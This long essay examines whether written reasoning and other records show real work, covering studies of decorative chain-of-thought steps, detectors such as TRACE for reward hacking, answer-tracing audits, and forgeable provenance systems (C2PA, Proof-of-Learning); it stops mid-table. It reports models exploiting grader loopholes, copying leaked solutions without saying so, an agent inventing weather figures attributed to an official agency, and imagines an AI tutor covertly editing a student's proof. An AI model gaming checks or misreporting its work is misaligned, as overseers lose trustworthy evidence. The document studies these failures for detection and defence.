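Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, used planted mistakes to score each step of the reasoning. They made small changes to the numbers in a step, in the steps before it, or in both, and then forced an answer. Let p be the probability that the model gives its original answer. The first subscript is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are altered, and the second does the same for the step itself. The score is

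½ ( |p₁₁ − p₁₀| + |p₀₁ − p₀₀| ).

Suppose altering a recheck lowers p only from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.60 to 0.20 when they contain errors. The score is ½(0.01 + 0.40), or about 0.2. A test that altered only the recheck would make the recheck look useless, although it can rescue the answer when earlier steps are wrong.

Zhao and colleagues call a step *decorative* if it scores 0.005 or less. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 30% of the steps were decorative for Nemotron3-Super-120B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B. Some of these steps were rechecks. Even with a correct check in its reasoning, the model gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered steps. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left accuracy largely unchanged, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

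In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (ICML 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step, they converted the model's internal state into a probability for the correct answer, counted the model as committed if this was above 0.3, and checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 91.6% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on a set of knowledge questions to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a set of planning problems.

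A step counts as a match if the answer is absent from both the text and the internal state, whatever the step contributes. It can count as a mismatch if the text mentions the right answer only as one possibility. A match rate of 61.9% therefore doesn't mean that 61.9% of the steps were useful or honest.

In 58.0% of the mismatches that Li and colleagues flagged, the text continued but the internal probability hardly moved. In follow-up experiments, replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost unchanged, and cutting the reasoning off there gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step. Written reasoning can still help a model find its answer even when it is a poor guide to when the model found it. Chains of thought tended to improve accuracy most on the tasks where the timing of the text and the internal probability matched least, although this correlation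 depended heavily on the planning problems.

The wording of a chain of thought may not matter. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots could replace the readable text.

### How soon the reasoning earns the reward

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a method for detecting cheating that the written reasoning doesn't reveal. It assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the task, so a cheating model should be able to earn the reward after only a little of its reasoning. An early answer can come from a leak, but it can also come from an easy question.

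To test it, they trained models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one version of the mathematics task, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. In one response to the second version, the model calculated 115,200 for a problem about arranging books, then added a minus sign to its answer.

TRACE works as follows:

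1. Cut the chain of thought off at several points.
2. At each point, make the model answer immediately. For mathematics, the team collected five answers per point.
3. Calculate the average reward those answers earn.
4. Plot this average against the share of the reasoning that the model was allowed to keep. The area under the curve is the TRACE score.
5. Flag the response if its score is higher than the model's average score before the training began.

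Two made-up responses show the difference:

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model works out the answer | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| The model copies a leaked answer | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with monitors, which were language models that read the full chain of thought and looked for cheating. They measured both by F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. In one experiment with leaked answers in the prompt, TRACE came close to 1 on mathematics, while the monitor leveled off near 0.7. On programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. The monitor did better on mathematics when the model had to calculate something to use the leak, because the calculation then appeared in the text.

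The team determined which responses had used a leaked answer by replacing it with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed. This test is more direct evidence of an answer's source than the TRACE score, but it works only if the investigator already knows about the leak. TRACE can help find unknown leaks. When the team sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed, it identified the ID numbers.

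TRACE's main weakness is that performative reasoning can look like cheating. A model that answers an easy question immediately and then writes three pages of reasoning also gets a high score. DeepSeek-R1 would probably get many such scores on MMLU, even with no loophole to exploit. Wang and colleagues used difficult problems for training, and they suggest measuring how much a model overthinks on clean questions and adjusting the threshold. They used the score only for detection. Training against visible signs of misconduct can remove those signs without stopping the misconduct.

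Probes may help to separate these cases, because researchers can train them to recognize rationalization rather than an early answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) did this for models given hints in *Catching rationalization in the act*. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted rationalization of the hinted answer about as well as a monitor that read the whole chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than the monitor.

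### Right answers by the wrong method

In other cases the written solution shows the shortcut, but the benchmark checks only the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, August 2026) studies such cases in difficult science and mathematics problems. It calls a solution a hack if it reaches the right answer but uses a search, a guess or a remembered formula in place of the essential step the problem is meant to test. A method doesn't count as a hack just because it differs from the official solution. Trying every case is acceptable if the solution shows that it has covered them all.

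One problem was to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root to estimate their size, listed the primes nearby, and multiplied runs of six until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the number theory that the problem was supposed to test. But a number has only one factorization into primes, so the match proves that the answer is correct. The method matters here only if the goal is to measure a skill rather than to find the primes.

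Experts with doctorates labeled 300 solutions. The team used these labels to develop a panel of three language models, which judged 3,528 solutions from eleven models. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Among credited answers on the two harder tiers, the share of hacks ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model that the team included as a weak reference. The next-highest share was 28.8%.

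Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds because, on the experts' sample, the panel missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged only 17% of the sound solutions. At those error rates, though, misses outnumber false alarms only when hacks make up more than about 30% of the solutions, so some of the lower figures could be too high. The increase with difficulty is more convincing, since it appeared in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

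They also told three of the stronger models to avoid shortcuts and to decline any problem they could not solve rigorously. The table compares the standard prompt with the strictest version of this instruction.

| | Standard prompt | Strictest instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 41.5% | 33.3% |
| Right answers without a hack | 34.7% | 31.3% |
| Solutions with a hack | 22.3% | 6.9% |
| Declined to answer | 0% | 22.5% |

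The models lost 8.2 percentage points of accuracy, of which 4.8 had come from hacks. The other 3.4 had come from sound solutions, so the instruction also discouraged some legitimate work.

The panel saw only the problem and the written solution, so it could catch a model that wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed", but not one that guessed and then wrote a clean derivation. Written reasoning is better evidence that a model took a shortcut than that it didn't, because a model has little to gain from pretending to guess.

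### Unused reasoning and deception

These studies give good evidence that written reasoning is often not the cause of the answer. Researchers forced early answers, altered numbers and replaced text. With each method, they found steps that made little or no difference to the answer. How common such steps are depends on the model, the task and the test. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, as Quanta Magazine notes, so outsiders can't easily repeat these tests on the strongest models.

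These studies do not show that models write this text in order to deceive. Ordinary training could produce the same text without any such aim. Boppana and colleagues point out that reasoning models learn mainly from rewards for their final answers. Those rewards favor relevant and mostly accurate reasoning, but they do little to make the model write briefly or reveal that it has already settled on an answer. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains of thought. The hint experiments do not demonstrate an intention to deceive either, as TecnoAndroid points out.

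The programming experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest to showing deception. Its prompt contained a solution, told the model not to cheat, and told it to say so if it used the solution. The trained models often used it anyway without saying so, and wrote reasoning that looked like ordinary problem-solving, which would mislead a reader who trusted it. But the reward depended on passing the tests, not on disclosure, so training could have taught the models to copy the solution without teaching them anything about the reader. To test for deception, researchers would need to check whether the false account depends on what the model expects its reader to believe.

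## Faked and arranged human effort

Intent is easier to establish when the record comes from students or office workers. Someone who pays for software that types an essay into a document at human speed, with fake typos, is plainly trying to mislead whoever checks how the essay was written.

### Drafts and keystrokes for show

Many teachers began checking drafts because they didn't trust software that claims to recognize AI-written text. EdSurge (2024) reported that they were asking students for access to a document's version history, often called *process tracking*. Even companies that sell AI detectors admit that their tools misidentify about 4% of student-written material. But Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, cites a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native speakers of English.

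A version history can expose a student who pastes 1,000 words into a document one minute before the deadline. Software makers responded with *autotypers*, which enter finished text slowly and add typos, deletions and revisions. A New York Times report, reprinted as The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), describes many competing autotypers advertised to school and college students on TikTok and YouTube. Grammarly offers professors a tool that analyzes version histories, and also offers students tools that write text and make it sound less like AI.

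Some students use an autotyper to forge a draft history. Others stage one by retyping an AI-written essay by hand and pretending to edit it, according to *How Students Try to Avoid AI Detection*, a blog post by Pangram, which sells AI detection. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (Condrey, 2026) makes the general point that keystroke timing can confirm that a person operated the keyboard, but not that the person originated the text.

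It is hard to say how common this is. The Times report gives no figure for autotypers. It mentions a large study in which about 9% of students admitted to outright cheating of any kind, but that figure includes only those willing to confess. Timothy Paustian, a bacteriology professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, once hid a line in an assignment that told any AI to mention the color orange. He caught 60 of 350 students this way, according to The Jakarta Post's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026). The trap could catch only students who gave the instructions to a chatbot and didn't notice the mention of orange in its answer. It no longer works well, because current models ignore such lines and careful students delete them.

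Employers who measure activity have the same problem. In May 2024 the US bank Wells Fargo fired more than a dozen people in its wealth- and investment-management unit. Its regulatory disclosures cited "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work", according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024). British police forces dismissed more than fifty officers and civilian staff over three years for faking work at home, according to a Times count cited in Mondaq's *Police Sacks 50 Keyboard Jammers Who Faked Working From Home*. In Durham, a detective's "i" key registered more than 16,000 presses in one morning. After a tip-off, Greater Manchester Police used software that looks for unusual keyboard activity and found 28 people jamming their keys with staplers, drink cans and other objects.

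These counts cover only the people who got caught, and crude fakes are the easiest to catch. One sergeant weighed down her keyboard with the corner of a picture frame. She drew attention because she logged three to eight times as many keystrokes as colleagues in similar roles, according to Avon and Somerset Police's *Sgt X dismissed without notice after gross misconduct ruling* (2026). A device that produced an ordinary number of keystrokes would not have stood out this way. The sergeant said she wanted to keep the laptop from going to sleep so she could monitor calls on another screen. The misconduct panel still found that she had given a false impression of working, but if her account is true, she was doing some work while the keyboard produced a false record.

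Police forces could search their data for odd patterns, but universities have more often turned to work they can watch. Some US professors now pair take-home essays with oral exams. A student quoted in Entrepreneur's *Students Are Increasingly Using AI to Cheat* said Harvard professors have given pen-and-paper tests more weight. In August 2026 the British think tank Policy Exchange called for an immediate end to unsupervised remote exams, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (2026). Paustian has mostly given up on classic writing assignments for lower-level classes and is considering video debates, though he sees no guarantee that students won't read out AI-written text in those too.

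England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, published its own research, *Making AI work for students*, in November 2026. It drew on the views of 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions. Goldbach quotes the report's conclusion that students could complete many assessments to a high standard using AI tools, with little engagement of their own. The finding is based on opinions about how easy it is to cheat, so it doesn't measure how many students do.

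### Three imaginary evenings

In all these cases, the person checking wants to know whether someone worked, and the person being checked produces the fake. The case of an AI tutor rewarded for its student's own solutions is more complicated, because the tutor may deceive the student as badly as it deceives the school. Three hypothetical evenings show how this could happen, each ending with a correct proof in the student's file.

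On the first evening, the tutor dictates the proof and the student types it. On the second, she works for two hours and gets close, but one inequality points the wrong way. The tutor reverses it while she is making tea, and she finishes the argument believing that she proved all of it. On the third, the tutor replaces the school's problem with an easier one that it predicts she can just manage. She struggles for two hours and solves it without help.

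She did none of the reasoning behind the dictated proof. A keystroke log would not reveal this, but a sufficiently full record of what she did, such as a video of the evening with sound, would.

In the example of the corrected inequality, the student did all but one step of the reasoning. The tutor made the correction while she was in the kitchen, so no record of her behavior contains it, but a log of the tutor's edits would show it. If the tutor had instead left a textbook open at the right page, the only trace in her behavior might be a sudden burst of progress, which could also come from having a good idea.

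When the problem is secretly swapped for an easier one, the effort and reasoning are all the student's own, but she and the school are wrong about which problem she solved. A student whose school openly assigned the easier problem could make the same false starts and write the same final line. Their keystrokes, facial expressions and even brain scans could be identical, so no test of the student's behavior can distinguish the secret swap from the open assignment.

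The school could still catch this swap by comparing the problem in the file with the one it set. That check doesn't help if the school lets the tutor choose the problems. A log would then show the tutor picking an easy problem for a struggling student. The tutor might have picked it because the student needed the practice, or because it was the surest way to get a reward, and even a complete list of the tutor's actions might not show which reason was the real one.

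The hidden correction and the secret swap are thought experiments, but researchers have observed something close to the first evening. A Stanford review of 52 studies, published in November 2026, examined what happens when students have AI do their work. According to EdexLive's *Stanford University review questions AI's role in student learning*, one of these studies found that beginners at a Canadian university could finish programming tasks with complete AI-written solutions but understood little of what they had handed in. Across the studies, according to Meltzer's *AI tools might help teachers. Students?*, students who had used AI to produce essays or solve problems later did worse than others when they had to work without it.

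One of the reviewed studies found indirect signs of this in ordinary practice data. On an adaptive mathematics platform in the US, text problems were easier to paste into a chatbot than problems with graphs. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on text problems than on graph problems, and their results on supervised tests fell on text problems relative to graph problems. The researchers concluded only that students may have skipped some of the thinking. Nobody observed this directly, but a general decline in effort would not easily explain why text problems were affected more than graph problems.

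### Difficulty and competence

Whether the student has achieved anything on each evening depends on what an achievement is. The philosopher Gwen Bradford gives the most developed answer in *Achievement* (2015). In a summary in *Featured Philosop-her*, Bradford (2016) describes an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product.

The product of an achievement doesn't have to be valuable. Standing on top of Mount Everest has no value in itself, but climbing there is an achievement and arriving by helicopter hardly is. Difficulty is relative to the person, so tying a pair of shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. Achievements also require competence, so results that just happen to someone don't count. Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) gives the example of a lottery winner, who gets a very unlikely result without using any relevant skill. Bradford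 traces the value of achievements to the human capacities they exercise. Difficulty exercises the will and competence exercises reason, and on this theory people flourish by using both.

On this account, the dictated proof is not the student's achievement, even if typing it was exhausting, because she did not competently bring it about. It may not be much of an achievement for the tutor either, if the tutor can produce such proofs without effort.

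The corrected inequality is harder to judge. Bradford requires only a *sufficient* amount of competence and deliberately allows for luck. The development of penicillin involved plenty of luck and still counts as an achievement. A student whose forty-line proof needed a single repair would therefore probably still have a real achievement, while a student who was secretly given the main idea might not. Bradford's definition sets no exact threshold between these cases.

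The secrecy may also matter, separately from the amount of help. In the book, Bradford explains competence in terms of justified true beliefs about what one is doing. If the tutor had pointed to line six and asked about it, the student might have learned why the inequality had to be reversed. Because the tutor corrected it silently, she has a false belief about how that step came to be right. The same correction can leave her with less competence when the tutor hides it.

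The swapped problem passes Bradford's test because her effort was intense and she understood how each line led to the next. The deception means she achieved something different from what she thinks, but what she did is still an achievement.

*The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) instead measures difficulty by how hard other people would have to work to compete with the result. On this account, if most of her class could solve the easier problem in ten minutes, her two hours of struggle do not make it a great achievement. To reward her effort, a school has to rely on evidence of her behavior, which people and tutors can fake, but it can measure how hard others find the problem without watching her at all. A reward based on difficulty for others would give the tutor less for the swap, provided the school knew which problem she had solved. It would also give little credit for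 patient work with a student who finds easy problems hard, which may be the work the school wants.

### Forgery as a false description

Bradford's definition settles whether there was an achievement, but it doesn't explain as well what is wrong with passing one achievement off as another. The philosopher Denis Dutton addressed that question in a 1979 paper on art. The usual puzzle about forgery is why a museum should take down a painting that has delighted visitors for years when its appearance has not changed. The writer Arthur Koestler thought this reaction was confusion or snobbery. In reward terms, he evaluated the outcome and ignored its history.

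In *Artistic Crimes*, Dutton answered with the example of a listener who admires the speed of a new recording of Liszt's piano studies, then learns that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the tape. The recording sounds the same as before, but the listener had been admiring a feat of playing that no one performed. Dutton argued that every work of art is partly a performance, in which someone solves problems within limits, and that people can't understand the work without some idea of what its maker did. In his view, a forgery is wrong as art because of its "misrepresentation of achievement", and naming the wrong author is only the most common kind.

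The example from Dutton that best fits the tutor is a musician who announces an improvisation and then plays a carefully prepared piece. The musician composed and performed every note, so no one else deserves the credit. But the performance shares the essential feature of a forgery, because the audience takes it to be a different kind of feat. The swapped problem has the same structure, except that the student, unlike the musician, doesn't know the truth, so she is both the performer and part of the deceived audience.

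The remedy, on this view, is an accurate description. Dutton thought that the engineer of the fast recording might deserve admiration as an engineer, and that the Dutch forger Han van Meegeren, who sold his own paintings as seventeenth-century Vermeers, had done something far from negligible when correctly described. Applied to the three evenings, this gives:

| What the tutor did | What the file suggests | An accurate description |
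|---|---|---|
| Dictated the proof | She proved it | The tutor proved it and she typed it |
| Reversed an inequality | She proved it alone | She proved most of it and the tutor repaired a step |
| Swapped the problem | She solved the school's problem | She solved an easier problem alone |

If all three evenings were described accurately, none would involve forgery, but only the last two would include something the school might want to reward. Dutton's and Bradford's theories therefore complement each other, because we can use Bradford's to identify what the student did and Dutton's to identify how that differs from what others believe.

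Dutton's claim that origins are part of the concept of art doesn't apply to every proof, since a reader who only needs a correct proof can ignore who wrote it. But the school treats the file as evidence of a performance, like an audience at a recital. Dutton also thought it a mistake to reject everything about a forgery, since its visible qualities remain. Similarly, the student could learn something from reading a proof the tutor wrote.

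Undetected fakes can also distort the standard that evaluators apply to later work. Dutton describes how van Meegeren's first false Vermeer was at least plausible, while later ones contained more and more of his own mannerisms. Because the change was gradual, each accepted forgery helped to authenticate the next, although some of the last ones look terrible today. *Forgery and Aesthetic Understanding* similarly argues that an undetected forgery does harm well beyond the work itself. The same thing could happen at a school that trains an automated grader on its accepted drafts. If a tutor wrote many of them, the grader would learn to treat the tutor's idea of a student's false start as typical, and an honest student's messier work might look suspicious.

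### Experience without the act

Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, tests whether people care about anything besides how their lives feel from the inside. The machine would stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank. Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug in for life and gave three reasons: they want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

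Nozick then imagined a *result machine*, which would produce in the world whatever result its user would have produced. This is a closer match for the dictated proof. The proof exists, and nobody has the illusion of having worked it out, but the student still hasn't done what the school hoped she would do. Nozick objected that such machines would live people's lives for them.

Because the inequality was corrected, the student feels the satisfaction of having got line six right without having done so. That small part of the evening resembles life in the experience machine, though the rest is real.

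Nozick's first reason doesn't count against the swapped problem, because she really did the reasoning that she seems to remember. The swap looks worse if, for ten years, the tutor secretly replaces every problem that might defeat her. She really struggles with each problem and solves it herself, but together the solutions give her a false picture of what she can do, and she can't correct it from inside her lessons. She meets only difficulties that the tutor has vetted, which is close to what Nozick disliked about a world that people had made to order. Someone who examined any single evening would miss this.

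Nozick's prediction about how readers would respond to his machine can be tested. In surveys that the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published in 2010, people imagined learning that they were already connected to such a machine. About half of those who were told nothing more about their real lives chose to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in may therefore be reluctance to give up a familiar life. This makes the thought experiment weaker evidence for the view that doing things matters, though it doesn't refute that view.

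### Obstacles that people choose

A defender of the tutor can point out that people constantly seek out difficulties designed for them to overcome. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but she accepts rules that forbid this and other efficient means because without them there would be no golf. Crossword setters and climbing-wall designers also aim for problems that people can fail to solve but usually do solve. If designed difficulty ruined achievement, nobody would have achieved anything in a game or in most classrooms.

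Bradford agrees, noting that people bake bread and brew beer in their free time even when they could easily buy better. This suggests that they value some difficult activities for their own sake. Bradford adds that difficulty is not the most important value, so nobody has to start washing clothes by hand.

The idea becomes more important in a world where machines could do everything better. Suits imagined a Utopia where no work is necessary, so a man who wants to build houses and another who wants to discover scientific truths can do so only as a kind of game. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers such a "solved world" at greater length and suggests that people could adopt *artificial purposes*, goals taken up to have something worthwhile to do. Such a goal can specify the means as well as the end. A machine that can produce a proof still can't achieve the goal of someone who wants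 to prove the theorem without help.

This answers the worry that chosen obstacles are unreal. But it supports the secret swap less than it first seems to, because both Suits and Bostrom describe people who choose their own obstacles. Suits's golfer knows the rules and accepts them, whereas the student accepted the school's problem and got a different one. An artificial purpose that excludes help is also easy to defeat without anyone noticing. If the machine quietly corrects a line, the person has failed at her goal, although every sign available to her indicates success.

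Suits himself ended with an uneasy vision of Utopia, in which the builders and truth-seekers conclude that lives spent on mere games are scarcely worth living. They persuade themselves that their houses are better than machine-made ones and that solved problems need solving again, and eventually they outlaw the machines. The vision suggests that some people need to believe their obstacles are necessary. An honest label would spoil the activity for them, which is a drawback of the disclosure that Dutton's view recommends.

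Video game designers have faced this trade-off. *Resident Evil 4* (2005) gets easier when a player keeps dying, without notifying the player, who may well have more fun not knowing. Teachers have a similar reason not to tell a discouraged pupil that they gave her an easy question.

Requiring a tutor to label every problem would be too strict. The student could agree in advance that the tutor will choose problems at her level, and the tutor could then report their actual difficulty to the school. The student would still meet each problem fresh, and the school would not mistake an easy success for a hard one. The school could also reward the tutor according to what she had really solved, so the tutor would gain less by making problems too easy. On this view, whether a choice of problem counts as teaching or arranging depends on what the student has agreed to and what the school believes.

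### Agreement to a steered choice

Consent can go wrong in ways that closely match the three evenings. The equivalent of the dictated proof is an agreement that nobody gave. Vasudevan and colleagues observed agents putting false patient authorizations on consent forms, although the patients were simulated. A false agreement is easy to expose in principle, because someone can ask the patient.

A patient can also make a real choice from information that someone has selected or worded to lead her one way. A 1982 study by Barbara McNeil, Amos Tversky and colleagues tested the effect of wording alone. People imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read that 90 of 100 patients lived through surgery, while others read the same figures as deaths, with 10 of 100 dying during it. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later reported that 18% of those given the survival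 figures preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those given the death figures. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible than clinic patients.

Of every 100 people who read about deaths, 44 chose radiation. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 26 of those 44 (59%) would have chosen surgery had they read about survivors instead. Suppose an assistant earned a reward for each signed consent to radiation. It could collect more than twice as many signatures by giving the number of deaths instead of the number of survivors. Every figure it gave would be true, and a video of each patient would show an adult reading the facts, thinking about them and signing.

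Arranging how options are presented works similarly and corresponds to the swapped problem. In an online experiment that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003, 42% of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82% when they had to opt out. Again, one person's answer isn't enough to tell whether their choice depended on the form.

Arranged choices can be defended in much the same way as designed obstacles. Figures must put either survivors or deaths first, and a list of options has to start somewhere, so a completely unarranged choice may not exist. A large gap between donation rates under different defaults also doesn't show that the higher rate is the manipulated one. When Johnson and Goldstein gave people no default and made them choose, 79% agreed to donate. The rate under the opt-out form was close to this, so it was the opt-in form that moved people away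 from what they chose when they had to decide.

Unlike consent, an achievement can be partly someone's own, so a teacher can give a student most of the credit for a proof with one repaired line. A surgeon has to either operate or not, even when the patient's agreement was only mostly free, so someone has to decide how much steering makes consent invalid. A useful test is whether the patient would still have agreed if she had seen the figures in the other form or the options in another order. The record of her decision isn't enough to apply this test, because it contains only the version she saw.

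## What stronger evidence can and cannot prove

A record that nobody has tampered with can still show an event that someone staged or arranged. Suppose a hospital distrusts its consent forms, so it films each conversation, has the camera sign the video with a secret key, and stores a copy where the AI assistant can't edit it. The assistant can then no longer invent a conversation or cut an awkward minute from a real one. But if it tells the patient only how many people die during surgery, and leaves out the other information they need to decide, the video will accurately record that conversation and pass every check.

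### Logs that reveal edits

A *tamper-evident log* relies on a hash function, whose short output changes completely if even one character of the input changes. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. If eᵢ is the content of entry i and H is the hash function, the hash of that entry is

kᵢ = H(eᵢ, kᵢ₋₁),

so it depends on every earlier entry as well. Suppose the AI tutor's log has 500 entries, and the tutor later changes entry 200 from "tutor dictated line 6" to "student wrote line 6". That changes the hash of entry 200 and of every entry after it. Anyone who kept the original final hash can recompute the chain and see that it no longer matches.

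The chain gives no protection by itself, because a tutor that controls the whole file can edit entry 200 and quickly recompute all the later hashes. Someone has to hold a copy of the latest hash outside the tutor's reach. If the school's server collects one every ten minutes, the tutor can still rewrite up to ten minutes of its work. A hash is a few dozen characters long, so the server could easily collect one after every entry. The school should also copy the entries themselves, since a hash can reveal a change to the log but can't restore the original.

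A matching hash guarantees that the entries and their order haven't changed since the copy left the machine, but not that the entries were ever true or complete. If the agent writes its own log, it can enter "patient consented" and seal the false entry along with the rest. Software that the agent doesn't control therefore has to write the entries, and all of the agent's actions have to go through that software. The Hugging Face incident, in which agents faked tool calls, shows why these safeguards matter.

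A trustworthy log makes some forgeries easy to expose. In an audit for Scale AI, Luo and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Fable 5 requested historical weather data and got an error. It then supplied three temperatures and attributed them to official Japan Meteorological Agency records. None of the three appeared in any tool's output, and the agent used one of them in the calculation that got it a pass. The log was enough to catch this, but the benchmark's grader didn't use it.

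### Photographs with a signature

The best-known standard for signed media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. As C2PA (2025) explains, a camera or editing program attaches a *manifest* to the file. The manifest contains digitally signed statements about the file's history, such as which device created it and what edits followed. It also ties these statements to the file, usually with a hash, so changing the picture invalidates the manifest. If an editor later crops the photograph, a new manifest can refer to the original, so a reader can trace the file back to the camera.

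A program that checks the manifest confirms that nobody has changed the file or the statements since signing, and that the signer has a certificate from an organization on an approved list. C2PA says explicitly that this doesn't establish whether the signer's statements are true.

An outside time-stamp authority can add its own signature to confirm that the file existed at a certain moment. This shows that the file was not created later, but a photograph stamped on Tuesday could still be five years old. The time of capture comes from the camera. Canon, which announced a C2PA system for news organizations in 2026, warns that this time depends on the camera's internal clock and may not be exact. A missing manifest also proves little, because social media platforms often remove or break manifests when they resize pictures.

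The standard also depends on the camera signing only images it has captured. Nikon (2025) launched its Authenticity Service for the Z6III camera on August 27, 2025. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw that let the camera sign an image from a different, uncertified camera. Nikon suspended the service on September 5, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, and an online checking tool accepted it.

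Horshack forged the image's provenance without breaking the cryptography, using the very device that people relied on to prevent forgery. The signature came from a real camera with a valid certificate, and nobody had altered the file after it was signed. The checks correctly confirmed both facts, even though the camera had never captured the scene.

Nikon then told the service's registered users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, and that the affected images could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reprints the email. Genuine photographs lost their credentials along with the fakes, because each certificate covered everything its camera had signed.

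Even this did not take effect everywhere. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that cameras could keep signing pictures if their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's service. The available checking tools also did not look for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack turned that check on, his fakes failed it. Nikon had still not restored the service almost a year later, in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

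A camera without any such flaw would still sign a photograph of a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses this with a depth check, which can verify that the subject was three-dimensional and not an image on a display. The check can't detect a scene staged with real people, such as two actors posing as a doctor and a patient.

### Records of how a model was trained

A developer may need to prove that it trained an AI model itself, for example in a dispute over who owns the model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021) proposed a log for this purpose. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It also records which data it used at each point, signatures of those data, and settings such as the training method. A verifier can repeat the recorded steps and compare the results. Checking was meant to take less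 computation than training.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) states the condition that a valid log must meet. For every step i,

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε.

Here θᵢ stands for the saved parameters, xᵢ for the data used next, and g for the training rule. The distance d between the recorded result and the repeated one must not exceed a tolerance ε. Some tolerance is necessary because the same training step can give slightly different results on different machines.

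The condition guarantees that each recorded step leads approximately to the next, but not that those steps produced the model. Suppose a thief has a copy of the finished model and invents a random starting point 100 away from it. With a tolerance of 0.1, the thief can place about 2,000 false save points on a straight line between the two, each 0.05 from the next. If the thief also picks data and settings that make every training step move the parameters by less than 0.05, each repeated step ends within 0.1 of the next save point, so the log passes even though nobody trained the model along that line.

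This is a simplified forgery, and a verifier could catch it by rejecting logs with suspiciously small steps. But *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* appeared in August 2021, five months after the original proposal, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* followed in 2022. Both showed practical ways to produce logs that could pass verification without the training the logs described.

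A trainer could strengthen the scheme by sending a hash of each checkpoint to an outside party during training. Someone who later stole the model would have no hashes from before the theft. This would not help against someone who really did train the model, but on stolen data that they described falsely, because the computation would have happened exactly as recorded.

### Tracing an answer to its source

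When an AI agent submits a number, an evaluator can search the run's records for its source. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, published in October 2026, does this for each value that makes up the answer and gives that value one of four labels.

| Label | Where the value appears |
|---|---|
| Derived | In the output of a command that the agent ran |
| Given | In the prompt or another input that the agent read |
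| Typed | In text that the agent wrote by hand into a file or command |
| Ungrounded | Nowhere in these sources |

The system uses the correct answer, which the agent never saw, to decide which values in the output to trace. A language model judges unclear cases, and a run counts as *gamed* only with a majority of three votes. A run does not count as gamed if the task allowed the agent to answer without computing anything.

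This is one of four checks. The system also reruns the benchmark's grader on the saved output, compares the agent's final claim with the result, and has the agent repeat the task five times to see whether its score stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail). The researchers applied all four to five agents on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments. Of the 84 passes the benchmark had recorded, 19 (22.6%) cleared every check.

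The agents did not necessarily cheat in the other 65. The reasons overlap, and several are unrelated to cheating.

| Why a recorded pass did not clear | Passes |
|---|---|
| The grader gave a failing result when rerun | 23 |
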